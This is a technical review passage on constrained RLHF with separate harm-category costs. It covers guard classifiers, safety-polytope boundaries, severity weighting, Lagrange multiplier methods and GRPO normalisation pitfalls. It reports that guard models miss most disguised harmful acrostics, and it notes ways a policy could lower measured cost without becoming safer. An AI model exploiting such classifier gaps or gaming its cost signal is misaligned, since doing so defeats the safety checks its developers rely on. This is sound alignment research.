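Guard models are ready-made classifiers that check prompts or answers for safety. Some, such as Llama Guard, can follow different lists of harm categories, so developers could use them as category costs without training their own. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven guard models on answers to disguised harmful prompts in Chinese. Some prompts asked for an acrostic, a text in which the first characters of successive lines spell out a message. All seven models missed most of the harmful acrostics, and on one type of acrostic the best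 model caught only 13.81%.

Across all the disguised prompts, the most sensitive of the seven models detected 63.52% of the unsafe answers, so a cost based on that model would have missed more than a third of them. Other language models produced most of the reference labels and human experts checked samples, but errors in those labels are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Another design uses a single network that takes the rule as an input. DeepMind took this approach with Sparrow, a dialogue system described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022). The researchers wrote 23 short rules, such as a ban on threatening statements and one on financial advice. They showed each participant one rule, asked them to make the system break it, and then asked whether it had. They used these judgements to train a model that predicts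 whether a conversation breaks a given rule. They then trained Sparrow to reduce predicted violations and produce responses people preferred, using one objective without a separate budget for each rule. In the final tests, participants got Sparrow to break the rule they were targeting in 8% of conversations.

A rule-conditioned model needs memory for only one network, but checking an answer against K rules can take K passes through it. It also suits incomplete labels. Sparrow's participants judged one rule at a time, so a conversation that tested the rule on threats had no label for the rule on financial advice, and the model did not have to treat that missing label as a "no". In PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, an answer with no label for a category may still contain a minor harm of that kind. A multi-head model can also skip missing labels, but only if the dataset distinguishes them from negative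 ones. A rule-conditioned model uses the same weights for every rule, so its errors are at least as likely as a multi-head model's to be shared across categories.

Written rules can also make a cost model easier to update, since developers can change a definition without adding an output. But the definition must match what they want to penalise. *CourtGuard* (2026), a framework for applying new safety rules without retraining the judge, points out a mismatch between BeaverTails and many moderation datasets. BeaverTails counts a harmful request followed by a refusal as safe, whereas many moderation datasets also consider the intent of the request. A cost model that takes this intent into account could penalise a policy for refusing.

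### Category boundaries inside a language model

Developers can also read signs of harm from the internal activity of a language model instead of running a full classifier. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, use a small encoder to turn one of these hidden states into a set of features z. They then learn several directions φ_j and thresholds ξ_j, and count the text as safe only if

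φ_j · z ≤ ξ_j for every j

Each inequality describes a flat boundary, or facet. The method is called the Safety Polytope because the facets together enclose a safe region. Chen and colleagues call the inequalities constraints, but they differ from the budgets in Safe RLHF, which limit an average over many answers. Each facet applies to every text individually, so a very safe answer can't make up for a harmful one.

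Training requires only safe and unsafe labels. The loss pushes safe examples to the inner side of every facet, but an unsafe example has to cross only the facet the algorithm assigns it. Different facets can therefore handle different kinds of harm, and Chen and colleagues found that they did. With the encoder, strong associations were more often limited to isolated categories, whereas without it a single facet responded strongly to eight of the 14 BeaverTails categories. When the researchers masked words in texts about child abuse, one facet was most sensitive to kidnapping, another to sexual content and another to bullying.

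This is encouraging for per-category costs because it suggests that harm categories correspond partly to differences that language models already represent. But the correspondence is loose, because the three facets split up a single BeaverTails category and so don't match the categories a developer would put budgets on. The associations are also scaled so that the best facet for each category always scores 1, so the scores show which facet fits best but not how well.

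In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) made the specialisation explicit by training a separate set of boundaries for each category. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They grouped the harmful examples by their features and used the centre of each group as a starting direction. On the language model Qwen3.5-9B, two boundaries worked best for 12 of the 14 categories.

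The instruction-tuned version of the model had an accuracy between 96% and 99% in most categories and 94.9% on misinformation. The results have no figure for sexual content. The base version's accuracy varied more, from 81% to 99%. On the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B, two boundaries were best for 10 categories, and accuracy on misinformation was only about 70%, even with a third boundary.

Uehara and colleagues also trained a single model on all the categories together to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. In a variant with cone-shaped boundaries, the category models averaged 97.1% accuracy on the 13 categories with results, compared with 95.1% for the single model, so they made about two-fifths fewer errors.

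The single model cannot tell one category from another, yet it scored between 93% and 96% on every category's test. This would be very unlikely if the tests contained many answers with other kinds of harm, so they probably contrast each category mainly with safe answers. A "privacy" classifier that flags every kind of harm could do well on such a test. Used as a cost, it would raise the privacy multiplier whenever the policy wrote about fraud or violence, and the separate constraints would behave much like one overall constraint. A better test for a category cost would include harmful answers from the other categories as negative examples.

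Neither method retrains the policy. Chen and colleagues steer answers by moving the hidden state back inside the safe region before the model chooses its next word. On Ministral-8B, this cut the average success rate of nine attacks from 55.77% to 3.25% and barely changed the model's score on a general knowledge test, although some answers to attacks became incoherent. Uehara and colleagues focus on detection, where their accuracy on BeaverTails was high. But in a small trial with flat boundaries on Qwen2-1.5B, the share of harmful prompts blocked rose only from 82.4% to 84.1%, while the share of helpful requests allowed fell from 96.5% to 89.3%.

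These boundaries could still provide a training cost for each category using little compute, since the distance by which an answer crosses a boundary is a score that equals zero at the boundary. Developers would need to take the hidden states from a separate, frozen model. If they used the policy's own hidden states, training could lower the cost by changing those states without making the answers safer.

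### Three ways to use severity

A category cost that only records whether harm is present treats a minor privacy violation the same as a severe one. Pandit and colleagues list this as a limitation of their classifier. If the data include severity grades, developers can use them as weights, as a cut-off or as separate constraints.

A weighted sum combines all the grades into one cost. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) gives the general form, though for factual errors rather than harm. If H_j is 1 when an answer breaks rule j and 0 otherwise, the answer's cost is the sum of w_j · H_j, where the weight w_j is larger for more serious violations. For privacy, a developer might use weights of 1 for a minor violation, 3 for a moderate one and 10 for a severe one.

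A cut-off sets the cost to 0 below a chosen grade, so the cost might be 1 for moderate or severe harm and 0 otherwise. Separate constraints give severe harm its own cost and a tighter budget than the one for harm in general.

The choice can change which of two policies looks safer. The table shows an invented example, with privacy violations per 1,000 answers.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
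| Minor violations | 40 | 10 |
| Moderate violations | 10 | 0 |
| Severe violations | 0 | 4 |
| Weighted total (1, 3 and 10) | 70 | 50 |
| Moderate or severe violations | 10 | 4 |
| Severe violations only | 0 | 4 |

Policy B looks safer by the weighted total and by the cut-off, even though only it causes severe harm. A budget of one severe violation per 1,000 answers would rule it out. The developer could instead raise the weight for severe harm above 15, which would make policy A look safer. But with any fixed weight, eliminating enough minor violations would still offset a severe one. With a weight of 15, eliminating 15 minor violations would be enough.

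Results from Yang and colleagues show that real categories can change places in the same way. They measured how often four language models gave unsafe answers to disguised harmful prompts, and how often those answers offered help of medium or high practical use. The table averages both rates across the four models, and its last column divides the second rate by the first.

| Category | Unsafe answers | Unsafe and highly actionable | Share of unsafe answers |
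|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 23.59% | 11.33% | 48% |
| Sexual and vulgar content | 23.03% | 11.68% | 51% |
| Violence and terrorism | 20.87% | 7.71% | 37% |
| Religious and cult-related content | 20.60% | 10.95% | 53% |
| Unethical content | 19.82% | 8.14% | 41% |
| Risks to minors | 18.58% | 12.12% | 65% |
| Illegal activities | 18.27% | 13.28% | 73% |

Illegal activities had the lowest rate of unsafe answers but the highest rate of actionable ones. A cost that counts all unsafe answers equally would put the least pressure on this category, while a cut-off at medium actionability would put the most on it. If the cost instead gives actionable answers more weight, the ranking depends on the weight chosen. Illegal activities rank worse than violence and terrorism when an actionable answer counts more than about 1.5 times as much as another unsafe answer, and worst of all the categories at about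 four times as much.

Separate constraints would keep the rate of unsafe answers distinct from the rate of actionable ones. Suppose a developer allowed up to 20% of answers in each category to be unsafe and up to 10% to be actionable. Violence and terrorism would exceed only the first limit, and illegal activities only the second. Training would then push the model toward fewer unsafe answers about violence and terrorism and fewer actionable answers about illegal activities. The developer would not have to decide in advance how many vague answers equal one usable set of instructions, because the multipliers would adjust the weight on each constraint during training.

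Severity can mean actionability, which is how useful an answer would be to someone who wants to cause harm. It can also mean the scale of the harm, which is mostly what the PKU-SafeRLHF grades reflect. A developer who cares about both would need a separate label for each.

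## Training with one multiplier per constraint

When each of K harm categories has its own cost and budget, training has to find K multipliers as well as a policy. In theory, the multipliers determine the policy, because each set of multipliers has a single best policy with a known formula. Training methods differ mainly in how much they rely on that formula and how often they retrain the language model as the multipliers change.

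### The best policy for given multipliers

Suppose the multipliers stay fixed. The budgets then add only a constant to the Lagrangian, and what remains is ordinary RLHF with r − Σ_k λ_k · c_k as the reward. The best policy is again π_ref reweighted, with this combined score in the exponent:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( ( r(x, y) − Σ_k λ_k · c_k(x, y) ) / β ) / Z_λ(x)

where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 1, a privacy multiplier of 2 divides the relative probability of an answer with a privacy cost of 1 by about 7.4.

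Substituting this policy into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the multipliers alone, the dual function:

D(λ) = β · E_x[ ln Z_λ(x) ] + Σ_k λ_k · d_k

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula for any number of constraints. D(λ) is never below the best objective value that a policy within the budgets can reach, so the right multipliers minimise D(λ). If at least one policy stays strictly under every budget, the minimum of D(λ) equals that best value, and π_λ with the minimising multipliers is the best policy within the budgets.

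The slope of the dual function in the direction of one multiplier is

∂D/∂λ_k = d_k − E[c_k]

with the average taken over answers from π_λ. This is the unused part of category k's budget, so moving downhill changes each multiplier in the same direction as Safe RLHF's dual update. Because no multiplier can go below zero, each category at the minimum either uses up its budget exactly or has a multiplier of zero, so a limit that the policy would respect anyway has no effect on training.

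The curvature is

∂²D/∂λ_j∂λ_k = (1/β) · E_x[ Cov(c_j, c_k) ]

where the covariance compares different answers to the same prompt. A covariance matrix never curves downward in any direction, so the dual function is convex, or bowl-shaped, and a downhill search cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

The curvature also gives the rate at which raising λ_k lowers category k's average cost, which is the variance of c_k divided by β. Rare harms have little variance, so reducing them takes a large increase in their multipliers. If each prompt has one safe answer and one harmful answer with a cost of 1, cutting the harm rate from 1% to 0.1% requires raising λ_k by about 2.3β.

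The covariance between two costs measures how raising the multiplier for one harm affects the other. If the same answers tend to violate privacy and assist cybercrime, the covariance is positive, and raising either multiplier reduces both harms. If avoiding one harm pushes the policy toward another, the covariance is negative, and raising one multiplier makes the other harm more common. If the two harms arise on entirely different prompts, the covariance is zero, and developers can solve for each multiplier separately.

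### One multiplier or two

A small example shows what separate multipliers change. In it, half of the prompts concern violence and half concern privacy. Each prompt has a safe answer with zero reward and zero cost, and a harmful answer with a cost of 1. The harmful answer earns a reward of 1 on violence prompts and 3 on privacy prompts. The reference policy chooses between the two answers at random, and β = 1.

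The formula for the best policy then gives harm rates of σ(1 − λ) on violence prompts and σ(3 − λ) on privacy prompts. Suppose the developer wants a harm rate of at most 20%, either on average or in each category.

| | No constraint | One multiplier (3.68) | Two multipliers (2.39 and 4.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm on violence prompts | 73.1% | 6.4% | 20% |
| Harm on privacy prompts | 95.3% | 33.6% | 20% |
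| Average harm | 84.2% | 20% | 20% |
| Expected reward | 1.79 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Expected reward minus KL penalty | 1.49 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

With one multiplier, the policy meets the overall limit but gives harmful answers to a third of privacy prompts. A harmful privacy answer earns two points more than a harmful violence answer, and a shared multiplier subtracts the same amount from both. The odds of harm are therefore e² ≈ 7.4 times as high on privacy prompts as on violence prompts, whatever the multiplier's value.

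The developer could instead tighten the overall limit until privacy harm falls to 20%. That takes a single multiplier of 4.39, which also lowers violence harm to 3.3% and the expected reward to 0.32. Separate multipliers keep both categories at 20% with an expected reward of 0.40.

The two multipliers are comparable only if both costs are averaged over all prompts. The cost c_privacy is then 1 only when the prompt is about privacy and the answer is harmful, so a 20% harm rate on half of the prompts corresponds to a budget of 0.10. The same holds for violence. Writing each constraint as a rate within its own category, with a budget of 0.20, would give the same best policy but multipliers of 1.19 and 2.19. This second form scales each multiplier by the category's share of prompts, so a category that makes up 1% of prompts would have a multiplier 100 times smaller and might appear to need hardly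 any pressure.

Joint rates make the multiplier for a rare category rise slowly during training, unless the developer gives it a larger step size. If the harm rate in that 1% category is ten percentage points over its limit, the joint rate is only 0.1 points over.

Each multiplier is also the rate at which the objective would improve if the developer loosened the corresponding budget. Letting another 1% of all answers violate privacy would raise the objective in the example by about 0.043, while the same allowance for violence would raise it by about 0.023. A shared multiplier forces these two rates to be equal, so the policy uses most of the budget on privacy violations, which bring in more reward.

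Tight budgets can make the multipliers very large. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives an upper bound for problems with several constraints. For any policy that stays below every budget, with a margin ρ_k in category k, Σ_k ρ_k · λ_k is at most the best unconstrained objective minus that policy's objective. In the example, a policy that always answers safely has a margin of 0.10 in each category and an objective of −0.69, and the best unconstrained objective is 1.49. The two multipliers can therefore add up to at most 21.8, and they actually add up to 6.8. Halving the margins while keeping the objectives the same would double this bound.

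### Alternating updates with PPO

The most direct way to train with several constraints is to extend the Safe RLHF loop from one cost model to K, with a separate dual update for each category's multiplier.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF already takes a lot of computation because it trains three models (the reward model, the cost model and the policy). With a separate cost model for each of K categories, there are K + 2 models to train. PPO also needs estimates of how much reward and cost to expect from a partly written answer, and Dai and colleagues estimate the two separately. With K categories, the same design needs K + 1 estimates, though one network could supply them all.

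The original loop keeps the policy's step size steady by dividing by 1 + λ, which works less well with many multipliers. The natural extension is to divide by 1 + Σ_k λ_k. If developers also put half of the KL penalty in the reward and half in each cost, the total penalty stays at β/2, as in Safe RLHF. But each category's share of the combined score shrinks as other multipliers grow.

If ten multipliers are equal and very large, each cost keeps only a tenth of its weight, while the KL penalty keeps its full strength. On a prompt where the reference policy is equally likely to give a safe answer or a harmful one with a cost of 1 in a single category, the harm rate at β = 0.1 cannot fall below about 12%, however high the multipliers rise. With a single multiplier, it could fall almost to zero. Dividing the KL penalty too would remove this limit, but it would bring back the shrinking penalty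 that Dai and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Safe RLHF changes the logarithm of the multiplier λ by an amount proportional to λ, so small multipliers barely move. With the step size from the third training round, a multiplier that has fallen to 0.01 needs more than 1,200 updates to return to 1, even if the average cost stays two points over the limit. With many categories, some will probably stay within their limits for long stretches, and their multipliers will be slow to react if the policy later exceeds those limits. Updating λ directly instead of its logarithm, and keeping it from going below zero, would avoid the delay.

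*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* uses a version of the loop that takes several multiplier steps for each policy update and keeps the multiplier below a fixed maximum. The maximum prevents runaway growth, but it has to exceed the largest multiplier that any category needs. In the two-category example, a maximum of 4 would leave privacy harm at 26.9%.

Pandit and colleagues penalise any excess over the budget with a fixed weight instead of learning a multiplier. In an idealised problem like the example, this produces exactly the right policy if the weight is at least as large as the multiplier it replaces. A weight of 5 would work for both categories, so developers would not have to tune K separate values. In practice, an overly large weight could make training jump between no penalty and a severe one, because the penalty applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds the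 budget.

### Solving for the multipliers before training

Huang and colleagues avoid the alternation by finding the multipliers first and then training the policy once. Because Z_λ(x) is an average over the reference policy's answers, answers already sampled from that policy are enough to estimate how new multipliers would change each average cost.

The procedure first samples many answers to each prompt from π_ref and scores them for reward and each cost. For a trial set of multipliers, it gives each answer a weight proportional to exp((r − Σ_k λ_k · c_k)/β), with each prompt's weights summing to one. The weighted average of c_k estimates the harm that the best policy for those multipliers would cause. If the estimate is over budget, the procedure raises λ_k. The process repeats until the multipliers settle.

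In the two-category example, this search gets close to the exact multipliers in three updates, without training the policy. Starting from zero with a step size of 8, the violence and privacy multipliers move to 2.12 and 3.01, then to 2.31 and 4.20, then to 2.36 and 4.33. The exact values are 2.39 and 4.39.

Once the multipliers are fixed, the problem is unconstrained. Huang and colleagues take pairs of answers and sample a winner from each pair, with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the combined score. They then train the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a model to preferred and rejected answers without a reinforcement learning loop.

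The method was tested on Alpaca-7B with one safety constraint, using 1,000 prompts and 128 answers to each. The test compared the predicted safety improvement at eight values of the multiplier with the improvement measured in a model trained at each value. Six predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval for the trained model, one of them right at the edge. In the other two cases, the trained model was slightly safer than predicted.

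The number of answers per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable multiplier, but with fewer than 100 answers per prompt, the estimated multiplier tended to be too high, especially for strict limits. This is a concern for rare harm categories. If only 1% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are harmful, a sample of 128 will contain about one harmful answer.

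Extra categories add little computation. Scoring 128,000 answers in 14 categories produces about 1.8 million scores, but a multi-head cost model can produce all 14 scores for an answer in a single pass. Developers can also reuse the scores when they change a budget, although they still have to retrain the policy. Each training run took about 15 hours on one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. Huang and colleagues estimated that this approach takes at least 25% less computing time than alternating methods, but they took the other methods' times from published reports or extrapolated them, and the hardware differed.

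They also developed a version that needs no reward or cost models. It first trains one policy for helpfulness and one for each safety property, then combines them. With 14 categories, it needs 15 preliminary policies, so avoiding score models requires more policy training as K grows.

Huang and colleagues also set each limit relative to the reference policy, for example by requiring the average privacy cost to fall by two points. Such a limit works with a cost model trained only on comparisons, whose scores have no meaningful zero. Adding a constant to the cost of every answer to a prompt does not affect whether the policy meets a relative limit, but it could change whether the policy meets a fixed budget.

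With one constraint, the average cost can only fall as the multiplier rises, so developers can search for the right value by repeatedly halving an interval. With several constraints, changing one multiplier can change every constraint's average cost, and Latham and Moharrami say that their convergence rates for one constraint do not carry over. Their bound on the curvature grows in proportion to K, the number of constraints, so in the worst case the safe step size shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

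Extra constraints have a much smaller effect on the statistical error bound. At 95% confidence, going from one constraint to 14 raises a logarithm in the bound from about 3.7 to 5.7. The bound adds this term to the number of features that describe an answer, which was 768 in the experiment, so the increase hardly matters. However, the analysis assumes that each true score is a weighted sum of known features and that developers can compute the policy's averages exactly, which is unrealistic for free-form text.

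### Retraining as the multipliers change

The one-shot method finds the best multipliers for an ideal policy that can give any probability to any answer. A real language model can only approximate that policy, so the trained model may miss the budgets even when the multipliers are right. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore repeatedly check the trained model and correct the multipliers.

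Iterative training starts from the one-shot multipliers. In each round, the latest model answers 600 prompts 64 times each, and the average scores of these 38,400 answers show how far the model is from each limit. The algorithm then updates the multipliers and trains the model for one more epoch of DPO. The total number of epochs is the same as in one-shot training, so the main extra computation is generating and scoring new answers. Adding harm categories again requires only more scores for each answer.

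Zhang and colleagues assume that, for every possible policy, some setting of the language model's weights comes within a parameterisation gap, ν, of it, both in answer probabilities and in KL divergence from π_ref. They prove that the resulting errors in reward and in the constraints are at most of order √ν if the budgets leave some slack and the dual function curves upward near its minimum. Cutting ν to a quarter would roughly halve this bound.

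The bound also contains the sum of the multipliers, so it becomes weaker if many categories need large multipliers. It does not explain why repeated training should beat one-shot training, because Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for the one-shot method, without an extra factor that appears in the bound for repeated training. Both results assume that each training step finds the best weights for the current multipliers, which nobody can guarantee for a large language model.

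The case for repeated training is mainly experimental. On Alpaca-7B, Zhang and colleagues set seven targets for safety improvement, from 3 to 9 points. The one-shot models fell short of the smaller targets and overshot the larger ones. The repeatedly trained models stayed closer to all seven targets and were more helpful at a given level of safety.

That comparison used a single constraint. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B to be helpful while meeting minimum improvements in both harmlessness and humour. They tried 14 pairs of targets, and the models generally came close to both. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 points when both targets were 0.20, but fell by 0.02 when both were 1.00.

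The harmlessness target seems to have reduced helpfulness more than the humour target did. With harmlessness at 0.30, raising the humour target from 0.30 to 1.20 reduced the gain in helpfulness only from 0.99 to 0.84. With targets of 0.95 for harmlessness and 0.55 for humour, the gain was just 0.27. A developer with separate multipliers could see this difference during training, since the constraint that reduced helpfulness more would have the larger multiplier.

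### Damping the oscillations

When policy and multiplier updates alternate, each update is based on conditions that the next one changes. If the policy is over budget, the multiplier rises. By the time the policy is safe enough, the multiplier may be too high, which makes the policy overly cautious. The multiplier then falls too far, and the cycle repeats.

In simple problems of this type, the average of all the policies from training can converge even though the latest policy keeps circling the solution or moving away from it. This is little help to developers, who normally release the last model rather than an average. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* proposes a correction based on predicting the next change.

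At each step, the method predicts the next policy and the next multipliers, then uses those predictions to make the actual updates. In the language model experiment, the researchers kept the usual PPO step for the policy and changed only the multiplier update. In place of the current excess over budget, g_t, they used

2 · g_t − g_{t−1}

Suppose the average cost was three points over budget at the last step and is now one point over. The ordinary update would keep raising the multiplier, but the corrected value is 2 − 3 = −1, so the multiplier begins to fall before the policy reaches its budget.

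For an ideal policy, the researchers prove that the last policy and multipliers converge to the best ones, and that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. For a real language model, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends partly on the smallest probability the policy gives to any answer, which is tiny for long texts, so the guarantee may not be very informative for a practical model.

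The proof covers any number of constraints, K. The step sizes it suggests shrink roughly with the square root of K, so steps would be about 3.7 times smaller with 14 constraints than with one. The correction requires storing only the previous excess for each category, which takes almost no memory.

The experiment used Alpaca-7B and one safety constraint. The corrected method met the limit and earned a higher reward than ordinary alternating updates. But the researchers chose large step sizes to destabilise the ordinary method, including a multiplier step of 0.5, compared with 0.04 in the third round of Safe RLHF. The results show that the corrected method tolerates poorly chosen step sizes, which would be useful when there are many multipliers to tune, but not that it outperforms a well-tuned baseline.

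### Barriers in place of learned multipliers

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *L3Ms Lagrange Large Language Models*, replace learned multipliers with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as the policy approaches a limit. They impose the constraints while fine-tuning the model on example conversations. This removes the KL penalty, so training need not keep a reference model in memory.

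The barrier implies a multiplier for each constraint:

λ_k = μ / ( K · max( d_k − E[c_k], μ² ) )

Here d_k − E[c_k] is the unused budget, and training gradually reduces μ. With two constraints and μ = 0.1, a category with an unused budget of 0.5 has a multiplier of 0.1, while a category over budget has a multiplier of 5. As μ falls, the multiplier goes to zero for a comfortably met constraint and keeps growing for a violated one.

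Adding the same barrier to the two-category example would automatically give violence and privacy different multipliers. At μ = 0.01, the policy would settle about 0.002 below the joint budget of 0.10 for violence and 0.001 below it for privacy. Those margins correspond to multipliers close to the required 2.39 for violence and 4.39 for privacy.

The method is also sensitive to measurement error. In a batch of 128 answers, random variation alone would move a joint harm rate of 0.10 by about 0.027, far more than either margin. A slight overestimate of harm could raise the multiplier to its maximum of 50. Dhillon and colleagues steady the estimate with a moving average of past batches.

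Because the formula divides by K, each constraint also starts out weaker when there are more of them. With 14 constraints and μ = 0.1, even a badly violated category has a multiplier of only 0.71. Privacy needs a multiplier of 4.39 in the example, which would require μ to fall below about 0.016. Dhillon and colleagues do not prove that their procedure converges for language models, although barrier methods converge in some simpler settings.

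The experiments used LLaMA-7B with two constraints at a time. In one set, the average answer length had to stay between a minimum and a maximum, and it did for all ten ranges tested. Only one limit can bind at once, so this was a fairly easy test of balancing constraints.

In the other set, the model had to reach minimum scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness. With both minimums at 3, the barrier method had a perplexity of 0.814 on the fine-tuning task, compared with 0.822 for learned multipliers (lower is better). The differences were small at other settings too. The barrier method's more practical advantage may be easier tuning, because Dhillon and colleagues found learned multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate.

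### What researchers have constrained so far

Searches of the preprint literature up to December 2026 found no PPO experiment with a separate cost model and multiplier for each harm category. The closest precedent comes from work on overoptimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a constrained version of PPO, introduced by Moskovitz and colleagues, that gives each of several reward models its own multiplier. The constraints hold each reward near the point where further increases stop improving the answers.

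That work also shows a practical problem with keeping multipliers within bounds. The original method passed them through a smooth function that limits them to between −1 and 1, which made them slow to fall after the policy had met a constraint. The later study clipped them at −1 and 1 instead, but it used only one reward model.

The table lists the constraints in the other language model experiments.

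| Work | Method | Constraints | Number at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Alternating PPO | Overall harm | 1 |
| Ji and colleagues, on PKU-SafeRLHF | Alternating PPO | Overall harm | 1 |
| *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* | Alternating updates with a capped multiplier | Overall harm | 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Multiplier first, then one training run | Overall safety | 1 |
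| *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* | Multiplier applied during answering, with no retraining | Overall harm | 1 |
| Latham and Moharrami | Reweighting of two existing answers per prompt | Minimum helpfulness | 1 |
| *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* | Alternating PPO with predicted changes | Overall safety | 1 |
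| Zhang and colleagues | Repeated training | Overall safety, or harmlessness and humour | 1 or 2 |
| Dhillon and colleagues | Logarithmic barrier | Minimum and maximum length, or helpfulness and harmlessness | 2 |

Ji and colleagues trained with a single multiplier, although they had labels for 19 harm categories. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they hoped to test several constraints as suitable datasets became available. BeaverTails already had labels for 14 categories by then, but their method learns each safety score from comparisons on that property, and BeaverTails doesn't have separate comparisons for each category. Using classifiers to compute each category's cost would be one way to avoid needing those comparisons.

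The experiments with two constraints are only partial evidence that this method would work for harm categories. Humour, length and overall harmlessness apply to almost any answer, so every batch provides plenty of information about them. A cost for child abuse or privacy would be zero on most prompts, and its multiplier would have to be updated from only a few violations at a time. Cat-DPO applies constraints by harm category, but it trains directly on preference data, so it doesn't test the PPO version.

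## Why a category's budget may not hold in practice

A multiplier can keep a harm category within its budget only if raising the multiplier makes the policy less harmful and the average cost used to update it is close to the true harm rate. Both conditions can fail, though most of the evidence for this comes from work on driving, mathematics and overall harm, not separate harm categories.

### Group comparisons and the shared denominator

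Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces PPO's estimates for partly written answers with a comparison between finished ones. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

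A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / std(r)

The result, A_i, is the answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60.

With several constraints, developers can combine the reward and the costs before normalising, or normalise each one before combining them. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the order matters. Combining first gives

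S_i = λ_r · r_i − Σ_k λ_k · c_k,i

A_i = ( S_i − mean(S) ) / std(S)

where λ_r is a weight on the reward. Let Z_r and Z_k stand for the reward and each cost after separate normalisation, and let σ_r, σ_k and σ_S be the standard deviations of the reward, cost k and the combined score within the group. The same advantage is then

A_i = ( λ_r · σ_r / σ_S ) · Z_r,i − Σ_k ( λ_k · σ_k / σ_S ) · Z_k,i

The weight on category k is λ_k · σ_k / σ_S instead of λ_k. Every multiplier affects σ_S, so changing one of them changes the weight on every other constraint. The remedy is to normalise each component first:

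A_i = λ_r · Z_r,i − Σ_k λ_k · Z_k,i

The table shows an invented example in which the privacy multiplier rises from 2 to 6. The reward has a standard deviation of 1, each cost has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the three are uncorrelated.

| Component | Multiplier | Weight when combined first | Weight when normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.58, then 0.30 | 1 |
| Violence | 2 | 0.58, then 0.30 | 2 |
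| Privacy | 2, then 6 | 0.58, then 0.90 | 2, then 6 |

When the components are combined first, tripling the privacy multiplier raises the weight on privacy by only 57% and nearly halves the weight on violence.

Within the group of answers to one prompt, the shared denominator scales every term equally, so the violence cost keeps its weight relative to the reward. The distortion arises between prompts, because each prompt has its own denominator. If no answer to a violence prompt has any privacy cost, raising the privacy multiplier does not change that group's denominator, so the distortion is probably milder for harm categories that rarely occur together. It should be strongest on prompts that can elicit several kinds of harm, such as requests for help with hacking, which can involve both cybercrime and privacy violations.

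Girgis and colleagues also make the reward weight and all the multipliers add up to one, so some competition remains after the fix. With 14 categories, there are 15 weights including the reward's, and if they started equal, each would be about 6.7%. If privacy's then rose to 50%, the other 14 would average about 3.6%.

### Tests in driving and mathematics

Girgis and colleagues compared the two orders in a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a set of mathematics problems, none of which involved harm categories. In the gridworld, an agent had to reach a goal while keeping its contact with lava and its time with a low battery within budgets of 1% each. When they combined the signals first, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. Normalising the signals separately let the rates rise towards their budgets and gave more consistent results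 across five runs.

In the driving test, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters had to avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, with a target of 99% for each. The drivable area was the hardest constraint. When the team combined the signals before normalising them, the multiplier for this constraint came close to its maximum, but the model still missed the target. Separate normalisation raised compliance on the first stage of the test from 88.7% to 92.8%, still below the target. PPO with ordinary multipliers reached 89.1% and avoided collisions better than either GRPO version, so the results are stronger evidence for separate normalisation within GRPO than for GRPO over PPO.

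The mathematics test rewarded short solutions and set minimum rates for correct answers, correct formatting and whole-number answers. The table shows the share of correct answers for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model size | Combined first | Normalised first | PPO with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

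The problem was clearest in the largest model. Its solutions averaged about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) when the team combined the signals before normalising them, compared with 257 when the team normalised each one separately. In the shorter solutions, the reward for brevity had partly overridden the constraint on correctness.

A budget on harm failed even more completely in *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026), which trained a vision-language model with a reward of 1 − p on harmful prompts, where p is the estimated probability that the answer gives real help with the request. The constraint subtracts a further λ · p, where λ is the multiplier, so the total score is 1 − (1 + λ) · p. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor 1 + λ, so the multiplier has no effect on those prompts. In three runs, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet the harm rate averaged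 10.2%, compared with 8.9% without any budget.

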